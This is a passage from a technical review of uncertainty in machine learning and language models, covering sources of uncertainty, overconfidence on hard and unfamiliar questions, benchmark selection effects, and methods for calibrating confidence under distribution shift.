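The two-way division has no separate category for uncertainty about inputs unlike the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) added one for image classifiers. Suppose a network gives 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog" for two pictures. The first is a blurry photograph of a kind common in training, where half such photographs showed cats and half showed dogs. Because the network has good grounds for 50/50, Malinin and Gales call its uncertainty data uncertainty, a "known-unknown". The second is an X-ray, which resembles nothing in training. The network has no grounds for any prediction, so they call its uncertainty distributional uncertainty, an "unknown-unknown".

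Their formula has three levels:

$$P(\omega_c\mid x^*,\mathcal D)=\iint \underbrace{p(\omega_c\mid\mu)}_{\text{data}}\;\underbrace{p(\mu\mid x^*,\theta)}_{\text{distributional}}\;\underbrace{p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)}_{\text{model}}\;d\mu\,d\theta$$

The left side is the probability that a new input $x^*$ belongs to class $\omega_c$, given the training data $\mathcal D$. On the right, $p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)$ describes which settings of the network's parameters fit the training data. For a given setting, $p(\mu\mid x^*,\theta)$ describes which lists of class probabilities $\mu$ are plausible for this input. For a given list, such as 50% cat and 50% dog, $p(\omega_c\mid\mu)$ is the probability it assigns to the class. For the blurry photograph, $p(\mu\mid x^*,\theta)$ should have a sharp peak at 50/50. For the X-ray, it should be flat, so that 90/10 and 10/90 are as plausible as 50/50. Averaging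 over $\mu$ gives 50/50 for both pictures, so they can't be distinguished by an ordinary network's output.

Malinin and Gales acknowledge that Bayesian statisticians count distributional uncertainty, the middle level, as part of model uncertainty. In principle, many parameter settings that fit the training data would disagree about an X-ray, and this disagreement would show that the input is unfamiliar. They separated the level because it is hard to choose assumptions for a large network that guarantee this disagreement, and because the remedy is different. The remedy for distributional uncertainty is to collect training data of the new kind.

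In practice, their networks had only two levels because they used a single parameter setting, which removes model uncertainty from the formula. They also trained the network to produce a flat middle term on out-of-distribution examples. The network therefore learned to recognize unfamiliar inputs from examples that its developers had to choose, and it is not guaranteed to respond the same way to other kinds of unfamiliar input.

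A year later, the third term was gone. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, write of "knowledge uncertainty" and treat "epistemic" and "distributional" as other names for it. They measure it as

$$\underbrace{I(y;\mu\mid x^*)}_{\text{knowledge}}=\underbrace{H\bigl(\mathbb{E}[P(y\mid\mu)]\bigr)}_{\text{total}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(P(y\mid\mu))\bigr]}_{\text{expected data}}$$

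They lost little by this change, because a network with one parameter setting has no separate model uncertainty to measure. Total uncertainty is 0.69 for both pictures. Knowledge uncertainty is 0.005 with a sharp peak at 50/50 (a Dirichlet distribution with both parameters at 50) and 0.19 with a flat distribution. The formula thus ranks the X-ray as less familiar. But it also assigns the remaining 0.50 of the X-ray's uncertainty to the data, although the network has no evidence about how noisy X-rays are. This happens because the formula averages over all possible values of $\mu$, most of which are uncertain predictions. The "data" term is therefore unreliable for unfamiliar inputs, since a model that lacks knowledge of them also doesn't know how noisy they are.

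### Whether shift is a separate source

The two papers don't settle whether distribution shift is a third source of uncertainty or only a cause of missing knowledge. The argument for treating shift as missing knowledge is based on the premise that more data removes both. For example, a model that has never seen an X-ray lacks knowledge about X-rays, and it can gain that knowledge by training on them.

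Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this premise is false if "more data" means more of the same data. In the proof's example, inputs are 0 or 1, and a hidden bit $J$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label of input 0 is always a fair coin flip, unrelated to $J$, and the label of input 1 is $J$. All the training data come from input 0, and the task is to predict the label of input 1. Even a million training examples give no information about $J$, so the uncertainty stays at $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. By the usual measure this uncertainty is entirely epistemic, because knowing $J$ would remove it. A single labelled example of input 1 would also remove it, because that label is $J$.

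The same thing happens almost as strongly when the relevant kind of data is rare rather than absent. If a share $\eta$ of the training examples come from input 1, the expected uncertainty after $n$ examples is $\ln 2\,(1-\eta)^n$. With one such example in a million, about 90% of the uncertainty remains after 100,000 examples. After concept shift, more of the old data can even be harmful. For example, more text from before 2026 would strengthen the outdated answer that 20 countries use the euro.

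Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source can remove and a part that only data from a different source can remove. This split differs from the one between missing knowledge and distribution shift, because missing knowledge can fall on either side of it. A model's training data may lack a fact from one obscure web page, which a larger crawl of the web would probably include. It also lacks the bank's card fee, which no public crawl would contain. Young's proof corrects the premise but doesn't show that distribution shift is a separate source of uncertainty. Someone who wants to merge shift with missing knowledge can still say that the right data would remove either.

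Even the corrected premise does not justify treating the two problems as one. Retraining the model may fix both in the long term, but a user waiting for an answer cannot retrain it. The case for separating the problems is that they can need different treatment at that moment.

That case assumes that a model may have learned a fact and still misinterpret an unfamiliar format. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* calls this "prompt-sensitive known knowledge". A fact falls in this category if at least one wording of the question gives the correct answer a probability above a chosen threshold and at least one tested wording does not. For example, a small model might answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France in English but fail when asked in Scots. Translating the question would help, but looking up the capital would not. Seegmiller and Preum's experiment with WildChat fits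 this account, since models with the same pretraining responded worse to prompts unlike their post-training data.

A supporter of merging can reasonably reply that this model lacks knowledge of Scots, but that stretches "missing knowledge" to cover reading skill as well as facts, and the two need different remedies. The survey's definition also has a weakness, because someone who tries a hundred wordings may find one that works by luck or because it gives the answer away. Evidence that a model "knows" a fact is therefore stronger when several natural wordings succeed.

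The other premise is that shift also undermines the estimate of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin with an unknown bias. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, a standard 95% interval for the probability of heads runs from about 50% to 70%. But if someone may have swapped the coin, the interval might not apply to the next toss, and more tosses of the old coin would only narrow it. Missing knowledge alone does not undermine the estimate. A person who knows no Swahili, asked whether a Swahili word means "head" or "tail", can give each answer 50% and be perfectly calibrated over many such questions.

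A confidence score can account for the chance of a distribution shift if the forecaster can anticipate the shift. For example, if the bank knows that one question in fifty concerns poetry, it can test the model on some poetry questions and adjust the score. However, Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that if nobody can rule out something completely unpredictable, there is hardly any way to reduce the uncertainty.

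The second premise is stronger, and it makes the answer depend on the reference set. Shift relative to pretraining data is mainly a cause of missing knowledge. Shift relative to the data used to fit confidence is a separate problem because it can make the confidence percentage unreliable even when the question is clear and the model knows the answer. Distribution shift is therefore a reason for doubt, but it should not be added to ambiguity and missing knowledge as a third quantity, because it casts doubt on the measurement of both.

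### Objections and replies

Kirchhof and colleagues reject the division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic for language models, partly because the seven schools of thought they list define it in conflicting ways. In the "kichwa" case, two plausible models are left, each certain of a different answer. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among plausible models, it is at its maximum here. If it means the number of plausible models, there is almost none, because only two are left. If it means distance from the training data, the amount depends on how many similar examples the learner has seen.

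Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict as well. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves errors that more data won't remove. Some researchers call these errors aleatoric because no straight line can do better, while others call them epistemic because a curve can. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite a comparison of many estimation methods in which the estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice they measured nearly the same thing.

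Their other objection is that dialogue can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty and back. When a user asks about the first Harry Potter film without naming a country, the conversation does not determine the answer, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask which country the user means, which makes the uncertainty epistemic. Once the chatbot stops asking, any remaining uncertainty is aleatoric again, unless it later finds another question to ask. Following Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, they conclude that uncertainty is labeled epistemic if someone intends to reduce it and aleatoric otherwise.

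These objections weaken the two-way division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty more than the division into ambiguity, missing knowledge and shift. We can define a question as ambiguous if a clarification would change the right answer, without mentioning reducibility. The label then applies to a question at one point in a conversation. When the user replies "in Britain", the question becomes a different, unambiguous one, so no uncertainty has changed from one kind into another. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves want to distinguish uncertainty from underspecified requests from uncertainty due to missing knowledge, because the two require different treatment. They also accept that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" remain useful terms, especially for choosing training data, as long as researchers state what they mean by them.

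The high correlations are a more serious problem for the defender. If estimates of two kinds of uncertainty rise and fall together, a clear definition does not help a user who has only the estimates. This leaves open whether any method can measure the sources separately, but a model's answers alone are not enough to identify them.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also calls the two-way view too simplistic and says that researchers use it incoherently. It proposes starting from decision theory instead, and distinguishing a model's uncertainty from its predictive performance and from the spread of the data. The bank could apply this advice by first listing what its assistant can do (answer, ask, search or pass the question to an employee) and how much harm each mistake would cause. Defining the sources by their remedies partly follows this advice, but it leaves out the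 harm.

Ou and colleagues find the two-way division too crude because it does not show where in the computation uncertainty arises. They distinguish four places: the input, the model's parameters, the probabilities of the next token, and decoding (the procedure that picks tokens). In their notation, an output is

$$y=f_{\text{decoding}}\bigl(P_{\mathcal V}(x,\theta)\bigr),$$

where $P_{\mathcal V}(x,\theta)$ stands for the token probabilities that parameters $\theta$ produce for input $x$. This helps an engineer who wants to know why two runs differ. Setting the temperature to zero, for example, removes the random draw at the decoding stage. But it does not teach the model the date of the splash piece, and it does not reveal which Georgia the user meant. The four places also overlap as causes, since Ou and colleagues say that input and parameters affect both later stages. Their scheme describes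 how answers come to vary, and a user who has to decide what to do next still needs to know why the model cannot be relied on.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues would keep the word "epistemic" and widen it. In machine learning it usually refers to uncertainty about a model's parameters. They propose to call any uncertainty epistemic if an available experiment can reduce it, where an experiment may be a clarifying question, a web search or a different prompt. For a question $x$ with possible clarifications $C$, the part due to ambiguity is

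$$I(Y;C\mid x)=H(Y\mid x)-\mathbb{E}_{C}\bigl[H(Y\mid x,C)\bigr].$$

Suppose a model is asked how many litres are in a gallon and splits its probability evenly between 3.79 and 4.55. The entropy is 0.69 before the user names a country and 0 afterwards, so asking removes all of it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that Hou and colleagues used the same quantity in 2024 and called it aleatoric, even though they recommended reducing it by asking the user.

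The proposal resolves that contradiction and suits systems that can act. Its main weakness is that it makes ambiguity relative to the model, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept as consistent with the idea that ambiguity depends on the interpreter. If a model always assumes American gallons and answers 3.79, its entropy is already 0, so the question counts as unambiguous under the formula, even though a British user gets the wrong answer. Defining ambiguity by the right answer catches this case, but someone other than the model must then judge which answers are right. The proposal also requires people to guess the possible sources of ambiguity in advance and prepare an experiment for each, a limitation that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge.

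Defenders of separating the sources of uncertainty can also point to practical benefits. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that knowing whether a question is ambiguous helps to predict a model's errors from its uncertainty. The study covered only English text and uncertainty measures based on the meaning of answers, and its trained predictors needed questions that people had already labelled as ambiguous or clear. It supports treating ambiguity separately, but gives less evidence about whether a deployed system could detect ambiguity unaided.

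### Hard cases

Real questions do not always fit one definition. In the table, "shift" refers to whichever reference set the case mentions.

| Question | Classification | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "When did Switzerland adopt the euro?" (false premise) | Missing knowledge, if the model does not know that Switzerland never did | Check the premise and correct it |
| "How many countries use the euro?", put to a model whose data end in 2023 | Missing knowledge, caused by shift since pretraining | Look it up, and distrust confidence fitted on old answers |
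| "What does a replacement card cost?", where the fee depends on the card and the model has learned none of the fees | Ambiguity and missing knowledge together | Ask which card, then look up the fee |
| "Whit's the caipital o Fraunce?", put to a model that answers correctly in English | Shift relative to post-training data | Translate the question, and distrust confidence fitted on English |
| "In which country is Paris?" | Ambiguous in principle, clear in practice | Answer "France" |
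| "Name a city in Italy." | Output variability | Give any valid answer |
| "How many hairs did Dante have on the day he died?" | Missing knowledge that nobody can supply | Abstain |
| "Will the next toss of this fair coin land heads?" | None of the three | Answer "50%" |

A question with a false premise can be unambiguous, even though the user may need to rephrase it. "When did Switzerland adopt the euro?" has only one accurate reply, which is that Switzerland still uses the franc, so a model that knows this has no reason to be uncertain. Without that knowledge, a model may invent a year, and asking what the user meant by "adopt" would not prevent the mistake. Asking for clarification does help if the user confused Switzerland with Slovakia.

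Questions whose answers change over time are harder to classify, because a missing date can also make them ambiguous. *Why Don't You Know?* lists unclear references to time among the causes of ambiguity. In conversation, "How many countries use the euro?" refers to the present, so the question is clear and only the model's knowledge is out of date. If a user asks the model to answer the same question in an email from 2019, the user might want either the 2019 figure or the current one. The model then needs clarification from the user, even if it has learned both figures.

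When two sources of uncertainty occur together, the order of the remedies matters. If a customer asks what a replacement card costs, a search may return several fees, and the assistant cannot choose among them until the customer says which card they mean. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) covers such questions with a "both" category, alongside unclear input and missing information. If only one label were allowed, the assistant would either ask which card and then guess the fee, or look up a fee for the wrong card.

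Taken literally, the definition of ambiguity would make most questions with a proper name ambiguous, including the one about Paris. There is a Paris in Texas, so a clarification could change the right answer, but almost nobody who asks means that one. The annotators for *Why Don't You Know?* avoided this problem by keeping an ambiguous question only if no reading was meaningfully more likely than the others. That rule works for building a dataset, but an assistant should also consider how much harm a mistake could do. A pharmacist who is 95% sure which of two similarly named drugs a customer means, for example, should still ask.

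How many hairs Dante had is an extreme case of missing knowledge, because the number existed but no one can look it up. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* calls things unknown to all people "model-agnostic unknown knowledge" and discusses unclear questions under the same heading. This grouping doesn't help in choosing a remedy, because the person who asked an unclear question can usually clarify it.

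The uncertainty about the coin toss comes from none of the three sources. The question is clear, the model has all the relevant knowledge, and the toss may be of a familiar kind, but the answer does not exist until the coin lands. The correct confidence in either outcome is 50%, and neither clarifying the question nor searching for information would change that. This is aleatoric uncertainty in its original sense. Forecasting questions often contain some of it, mixed with missing knowledge about the present.

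## How overconfident models are on hard and unfamiliar questions

Language models tend to be mildly overconfident on questions they mostly get right and severely overconfident on questions they mostly get wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy can range from 9 points on ordinary question sets to 52 on open conjectures, because accuracy varies widely between question sets while confidence usually varies much less.

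In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) had two reasoning models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, write down after each answer the probability that it was correct. The test covered mathematics, trivia (TriviaQA), expert-level multiple-choice science (GPQA) and short questions about obscure facts (SimpleQA). The figures below are from before the models had any calibration training.

| Questions | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, 7B | Accuracy, 30B | ECE, 30B |
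|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 76% | 0.21 | 75% | 0.14 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.28 | 53% | 0.30 |
| GPQA | 36% | 0.42 | 54% | 0.25 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.72 | 4% | 0.89 |

If confidence is too high in every bin, mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. On that assumption, the smaller model's mean confidence fell 20 points, from 97% on mathematics to 77% on SimpleQA, while its accuracy fell 71 points. The larger model's mean confidence rose slightly, from 89% to 92%. Both models are small and know few of the answers in SimpleQA. A model that knows more of them would have a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy at the same confidence, so these figures are a poor guide to the strongest current models.

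Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, also found that calibration error was higher where accuracy was lower. They tested nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the pattern held across 36 pairings of model and question set for both token probabilities and verbalized confidence. Verbalized confidence had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.14 on mathematics and 0.40 on question answering, even with the best of ten prompts for eliciting it.

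Hard questions are not always unfamiliar, and one experiment helps to separate the two. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Llama3-8B on school science questions from either the Easy or the Challenge part of the ARC collection, and took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. Training on the same kind of question made almost no difference on Challenge questions, where ECE was 0.17 after fine-tuning on other Challenge questions and 0.18 after fine-tuning on Easy ones. Difficulty made a large difference. The model fine-tuned on Easy questions had an ECE of 0.07 on Easy questions, where it was 93% accurate, and 0.25 on a set of commonsense questions, where it was 72% accurate.

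In each of these cases, accuracy and ECE add up to between 97% and 99%. The model's confidence was close to 100% on almost every question, so its overconfidence roughly equaled its error rate. The distribution shift was mild, since all the questions were multiple-choice and most were about science. A less familiar set of questions might have added a separate effect.

### Confident errors in five languages

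Many people will judge a model's confidence by its wording rather than by a percentage. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested three models from 2024 on 7,494 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt included ten sample answers, half worded with certainty and half with doubt, to get the model to express certainty or doubt in its own answers. People who knew each language well rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, from weak ("I think") to strong ("I am 100% sure it is"), and classifiers trained on those ratings rated the phrases from the two Llama models. The researchers then measured what share of the strongly worded answers were wrong.

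| Language | GPT-4o, all answers wrong | GPT-4o, strongly worded answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 11% |
| French | 24% | 16% |
| German | 22% | 15% |
| Japanese | 23% | 15% |
| Mandarin | 24% | 18% |

Confident errors and errors overall were both more common in every language other than English, by nearly the same amount. In all five languages, GPT-4o's error rate was 6 to 8 points below its average when it used strong wording. The additional confident errors therefore come mostly from lower accuracy without a matching increase in caution. Rathi and colleagues used machine translation for the French, German and Mandarin questions, which may explain some of the lower accuracy.

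The table understates the difference between Mandarin and English, because GPT-4o used strong wording in 80% of its Mandarin answers but only 42% of its English ones. Multiplying each share by the error rate among strongly worded answers gives about 14 confidently worded errors per hundred answers in Mandarin and 5 in English. These shares depend on the sample answers in the prompt, so they could differ in ordinary conversations. In German, Llama 3.1 70B's strongly worded answers were no more accurate than its answers overall, with 66% wrong in both cases.

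Hedging does not always protect the reader. GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, in line with how Japanese speakers write. But when bilingual participants chose between relying on an answer and looking it up, they relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. They also relied on strongly worded answers more often in Japanese (79% of the time, compared with 66% in English).

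### The selection effect

A benchmark can make a calibrated model look overconfident if its developers chose the questions by checking which ones models get wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 70% confidence in each and gets 700 right, so it is calibrated on this pool. A developer who wants a harder test keeps all 300 questions the model got wrong and 200 it got right. On these 500 questions, the model is 40% accurate and still 70% confident, so it looks 30 points overconfident. On the 500 questions the developer threw away, it was always right and looks 30 points underconfident.

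How much of the gap remains on a second test depends on why the model was wrong. If the model had a 70% chance of answering each question correctly on each run, a new run on the chosen 500 will bring its accuracy back to about 70%, and the gap will disappear. If it gives the same answers every time, the whole gap will remain. For a different model, the gap depends on how much its errors overlap with the first model's. A second model that was also calibrated at 70% on the pool might get half of the chosen questions right and so look 20 points overconfident. If its errors were independent of the first model's, it would show no gap.

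Choosing questions by topic doesn't have this effect on a model that is calibrated within each topic. A model that does badly on organic chemistry can learn to give lower confidence on organic chemistry questions, so overconfidence on a test of them is a real fault in the model.

Several well-known benchmarks select, to some degree, for items that models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions released in 2025, generally admitted a question only if leading models of the time had failed it. For SimpleQA, OpenAI's question writers looked for questions that at least one OpenAI model got wrong. ARC-Challenge consists of questions that two simple algorithms, one based on text search and the other on word co-occurrence, both missed. The mathematics problems that Finlay and colleagues used for training exclude any that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved more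 than 70% of the time. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) note in *Beyond Overconfidence* that the image benchmark ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs chosen because a network called ResNet-50 misclassified them.

The distortion is greatest for the models used to filter the questions. Their accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam had to be close to zero at the start, so their calibration error was roughly equal to their mean confidence. Newer models make only some of the same errors, so the bias in their figures is smaller, but its size is unknown. Estimating that bias would require running the newer models on the rejected questions too.

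Selection cannot explain all of the overconfidence, though. The 30-billion-parameter model was about 92% confident on SimpleQA and 4% accurate. To get that result from a pool on which the model was calibrated, someone would have had to discard about 92% of the questions based on this model's own errors. SimpleQA selected its questions using the errors of other models, so most of the gap between confidence and accuracy must be real.

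### Whether a correction carries over

With $z_i$ for the raw score of option $i$ and $\tau$ for the fitted number, temperature scaling corrects the model's probabilities as follows:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/\tau)}.$$

If four options have raw scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the top option gets 81% at $\tau=1$ and 55% at $\tau=2$. Changing $\tau$ doesn't change the order of the options, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. The developer chooses the $\tau$ that gives the correct answers in the fitting set the highest probability overall. The method adjusts only one number, so it can correct only one typical amount of overconfidence.

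Three studies allow a direct test of whether a correction transfers, because each fitted the same method on similar and on dissimilar data, then tried it on the same kind of test questions. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied temperature scaling to four open models and tested them on a mixture of multiple-choice exams. They fitted the temperature $\tau$ either on questions from the same mixture or on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers.

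Zollo and colleagues tested BASC, a method that estimates confidence without an answer key. The model answers each question in the fitting set twice, and the method records only whether the two answers agree. A small classifier learns to predict agreement from the model's internal state. A second step replaces the classifier's scores with the agreement rates observed at similar scores. For example, if the two answers agreed in 60% of cases with a score near 0.9, the confidence for such cases becomes 60%. After that, a new question needs only one answer. The method uses agreement as a stand-in for correctness, so it misses mistakes that the model repeats.

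The third correction is applied during fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues noticed that calibration was best early and then worsened while accuracy barely improved. They saved the early model and penalized the final one for departing from the early model's predictions and the way it grouped examples.

| Correction | Test | ECE uncorrected | Fitted on similar questions | Fitted on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
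| Temperature scaling, Llama 3.1 | Mixed exams | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Temperature scaling, Vicuna | Mixed exams | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| Temperature scaling, OLMo 2 | Mixed exams | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Temperature scaling, Mistral | Mixed exams | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |
| BASC, nine models | Mathematics | 0.102 | 0.046 | 0.095 |
| BASC, six models | Question answering | 0.293 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
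| Early-version penalty, Llama 3 | ARC-Challenge | 0.172 | 0.036 | 0.093 |
| Early-version penalty, Llama 3 | SciQ (science) | 0.064 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

All the corrections worked on familiar questions. On other questions, their effects ranged from almost the full benefit (OLMo 2, and Llama 3 on SciQ) to harm (Llama 3.1 and Vicuna).

The two results for Llama 3 suggest that a correction carries over to new questions when they need a similar one. Both corrections came from ARC-Easy, where the uncorrected model's ECE was 0.065. On SciQ the uncorrected model was overconfident by nearly the same amount, so the correction was about right. On ARC-Challenge the model was almost three times as overconfident, and the correction removed only half of the error. Nobody can confirm that new questions need a similar correction without known answers to some of them.

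How well BASC transfers to new data also depends on the score it uses. Zollo and colleagues also ran it on plain token probabilities, without the classifier. On familiar data, this version had the lowest ECE of their label-free methods, 0.069 on average. When they moved it between two collections of mathematics problems, its ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the uncorrected probabilities, probably because the same token probability went with different rates of agreement in the two collections. The classifier version transferred better, and it also reduced ECE from 0.135 to 0.076 when they fitted it on mathematics problems in some languages and tested it in others.

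Jin and colleagues concluded that no single temperature suits every kind of question, and proposed retraining the model instead. In their method, CALM, the lower level trains the model to give correct answers. The upper level adjusts a scale and an offset for each token to make predictions on held-out questions more spread out, which lowers confidence without needing an answer key. After training on Alpaca, ECE on the mixed exams fell for all four models, to 0.105, 0.038, 0.088 and 0.082 in the order of the table.

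Along with the improvement, Mistral's accuracy on the exams fell from 60% to 52%, and Llama 3.1 lost almost 6 points on average across five other benchmarks. The upper level also favors lower confidence whether or not confidence is too high, so it doesn't directly aim at calibration. When Jin and colleagues trained on questions from the exams themselves, CALM did worse than temperature scaling on all four models, and Mistral's ECE was 0.253, three times as high as after training on Alpaca. The good results on unfamiliar questions may therefore depend partly on how much each run happened to lower confidence. In a separate test with free-form answers, training on one trivia collection and testing on another reduced average ECE only from 0.085 to 0.067.

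### Training a model to state its confidence

The method of Finlay and colleagues, also called CALIBER, uses reinforcement learning: the model attempts each problem several times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Part of the reward is for a correct answer. Another part depends on the stated confidence $p$ and a target $t$:

$$R=1-(p-t)^2.$$

The model estimates its confidence before it starts to reason and again after it has answered. The target for the first estimate is the share of its attempts at that problem that succeed. The target for the second is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. If six of eight attempts succeed, the first target is 0.75 for all eight, while the second is 1 for six of them and 0 for two. The reward for the second estimate is 1 minus its Brier score, which favors accurate probabilities.

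The training used only mathematics problems, but its effect reached well beyond mathematics.

| Questions | ECE before and after, 7B | ECE before and after, 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.21 → 0.03 | 0.14 → 0.02 |
| GPQA | 0.42 → 0.09 | 0.25 → 0.03 |
| TriviaQA | 0.28 → 0.08 | 0.30 → 0.11 |
| SimpleQA | 0.72 → 0.30 | 0.89 → 0.40 |

This is the strongest evidence that a correction can transfer, since trivia has little in common with mathematics. For the larger model, the correction worked almost as well on GPQA as on the problems it came from. On SimpleQA, it removed more than half of the error, but the models were still 30 to 40 points too confident. They were right about 5% of the time, and the trained models' Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.21 were worse than the score of about 0.05 that a program would have gotten by giving every answer a confidence of 5%.

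The choice of targets mattered most on unfamiliar questions. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets, so that the first statement was judged by the single answer and the second by the success rate, the smaller model remained just as well calibrated on mathematics (ECE 0.02), but its ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.30 to 0.53. Testing only on familiar questions would not have shown which version was better.

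One of their comparison models shows how misleading such a test can be. They trained it to state its confidence only before reasoning. At 30 billion parameters, its ECE on mathematics was only 0.02, but its AUROC was just 0.51. Adding ECE to accuracy gives a mean confidence of about 80% on each of GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The model had apparently learned to state about 80% confidence on every question, which was close to its accuracy on mathematics (83%) but far above its accuracy on SimpleQA, where its ECE was 0.76.

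### Adjusting the model as questions arrive

Another approach, called test-time training, is to keep training the model while people use it, so that the correction can adapt when the questions change. Users don't supply correct answers, so the method needs some other signal to learn from. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) uses P(True), which is often better calibrated than the confidence a model states.

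Their system, SECL, monitors the entropy of the model's output and treats a sustained rise as a sign that the questions have changed. For the next 50 questions, it asks the original model whether its answer is true and then asks the same about several alternative answers. It compares the results because models tend to affirm whatever answer they see. If the stated confidence $c$ is far from this self-check $c^*$, a small weight update moves it toward the target

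$$\hat c=c+0.5\,\operatorname{clip}(c^*-c,\,-0.15,\,0.15),$$

where clip limits the difference to at most 0.15 either way. With a stated confidence of 90% and a self-check of 30%, the target is 82.5%. The changes accumulate from question to question.

Hedna and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on a stream of 2,000 questions, in four blocks of 500: school mathematics, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, a set written to provoke common misconceptions. They then ran the blocks in reverse order.

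| Model | ECE before | After, original order | After, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.189 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.149 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.173 |

SECL helped in both orders, but for three of the four models it removed much less of the error in the reverse order, even though the questions were the same. Learning from one block evidently affected a model's confidence on the next, and developers cannot control the order of users' questions.

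Despite the low ECE, the adjusted confidence was poor at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. AUROC after the adjustment was between 0.52 and 0.59 for three of the models and 0.64 for the fourth, and for three of the four it was lower than before. The Brier scores of Gemma and Phi were 0.254 and 0.251, no better than a constant confidence of 50%. The self-check itself was more useful for deciding which answers to check, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.72.

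SECL can only be as good as its training signal, the model's self-check. Hedna and colleagues chose these models because their self-checks were better calibrated than their stated confidence. SECL brought no improvement for Qwen 2.5 3B, whose self-check was less well calibrated than its stated confidence. When the researchers replaced the self-check with agreement among ten samples, Llama 3.2 3B had an ECE of 0.43 after training, far worse than without training.

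### Conformal prediction when the settings change

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers. In its simplest version, the developer takes questions whose right answers are known, scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. With $n$ questions and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the score in position $\lceil 0.9(n+1)\rceil$. For 99 questions, this is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the system returns every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

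Zhao's point that the method's guarantee does not hold under a shift is usually applied to shifts in the questions. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions the same and varied the model's temperature and quantization (the numerical precision of its stored weights). Operators often change both settings to save memory or to suit a product. The audit covered eight models with up to 7 billion parameters, four benchmarks and twelve combinations of settings.

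The answer sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. On MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), they did so 90.2% of the time when the developers fitted the cutoff under the same settings they ran the model with. When they fitted it under other settings and then ran the model at a temperature of 0.5 with 4-bit weights, coverage fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case. The corresponding figures for a commonsense benchmark were 91.2%, 82.7% and 78.9%. On a dataset of mobile phone commands, average coverage stayed within a few percentage points of the target.

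Lowering the temperature alone can push the right option below a probability cutoff. Suppose a model gives the wrong option a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2, so a cutoff of 0.15 includes both. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.94 and 0.06. The right option is now below the cutoff, though the model ranks the options as before.

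Doula and Mühlhäuser restored coverage in nearly all cases by fitting a cutoff for every combination of settings and using the most lenient one. This makes the sets larger and therefore less informative. It also requires a complete list of the settings that might occur, which an operator can provide, but nobody can list every question that users might ask.

### Underconfidence and recent image classifiers

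Overconfidence under shift is common but not universal. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on unanswerable questions, and there is more systematic evidence of underconfidence in image classification. Hekler and colleagues compared three older networks, including ResNet-50, with three more recent ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The recent networks were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt reached 86% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer, an older network, reached 82% with an ECE of 0.038.

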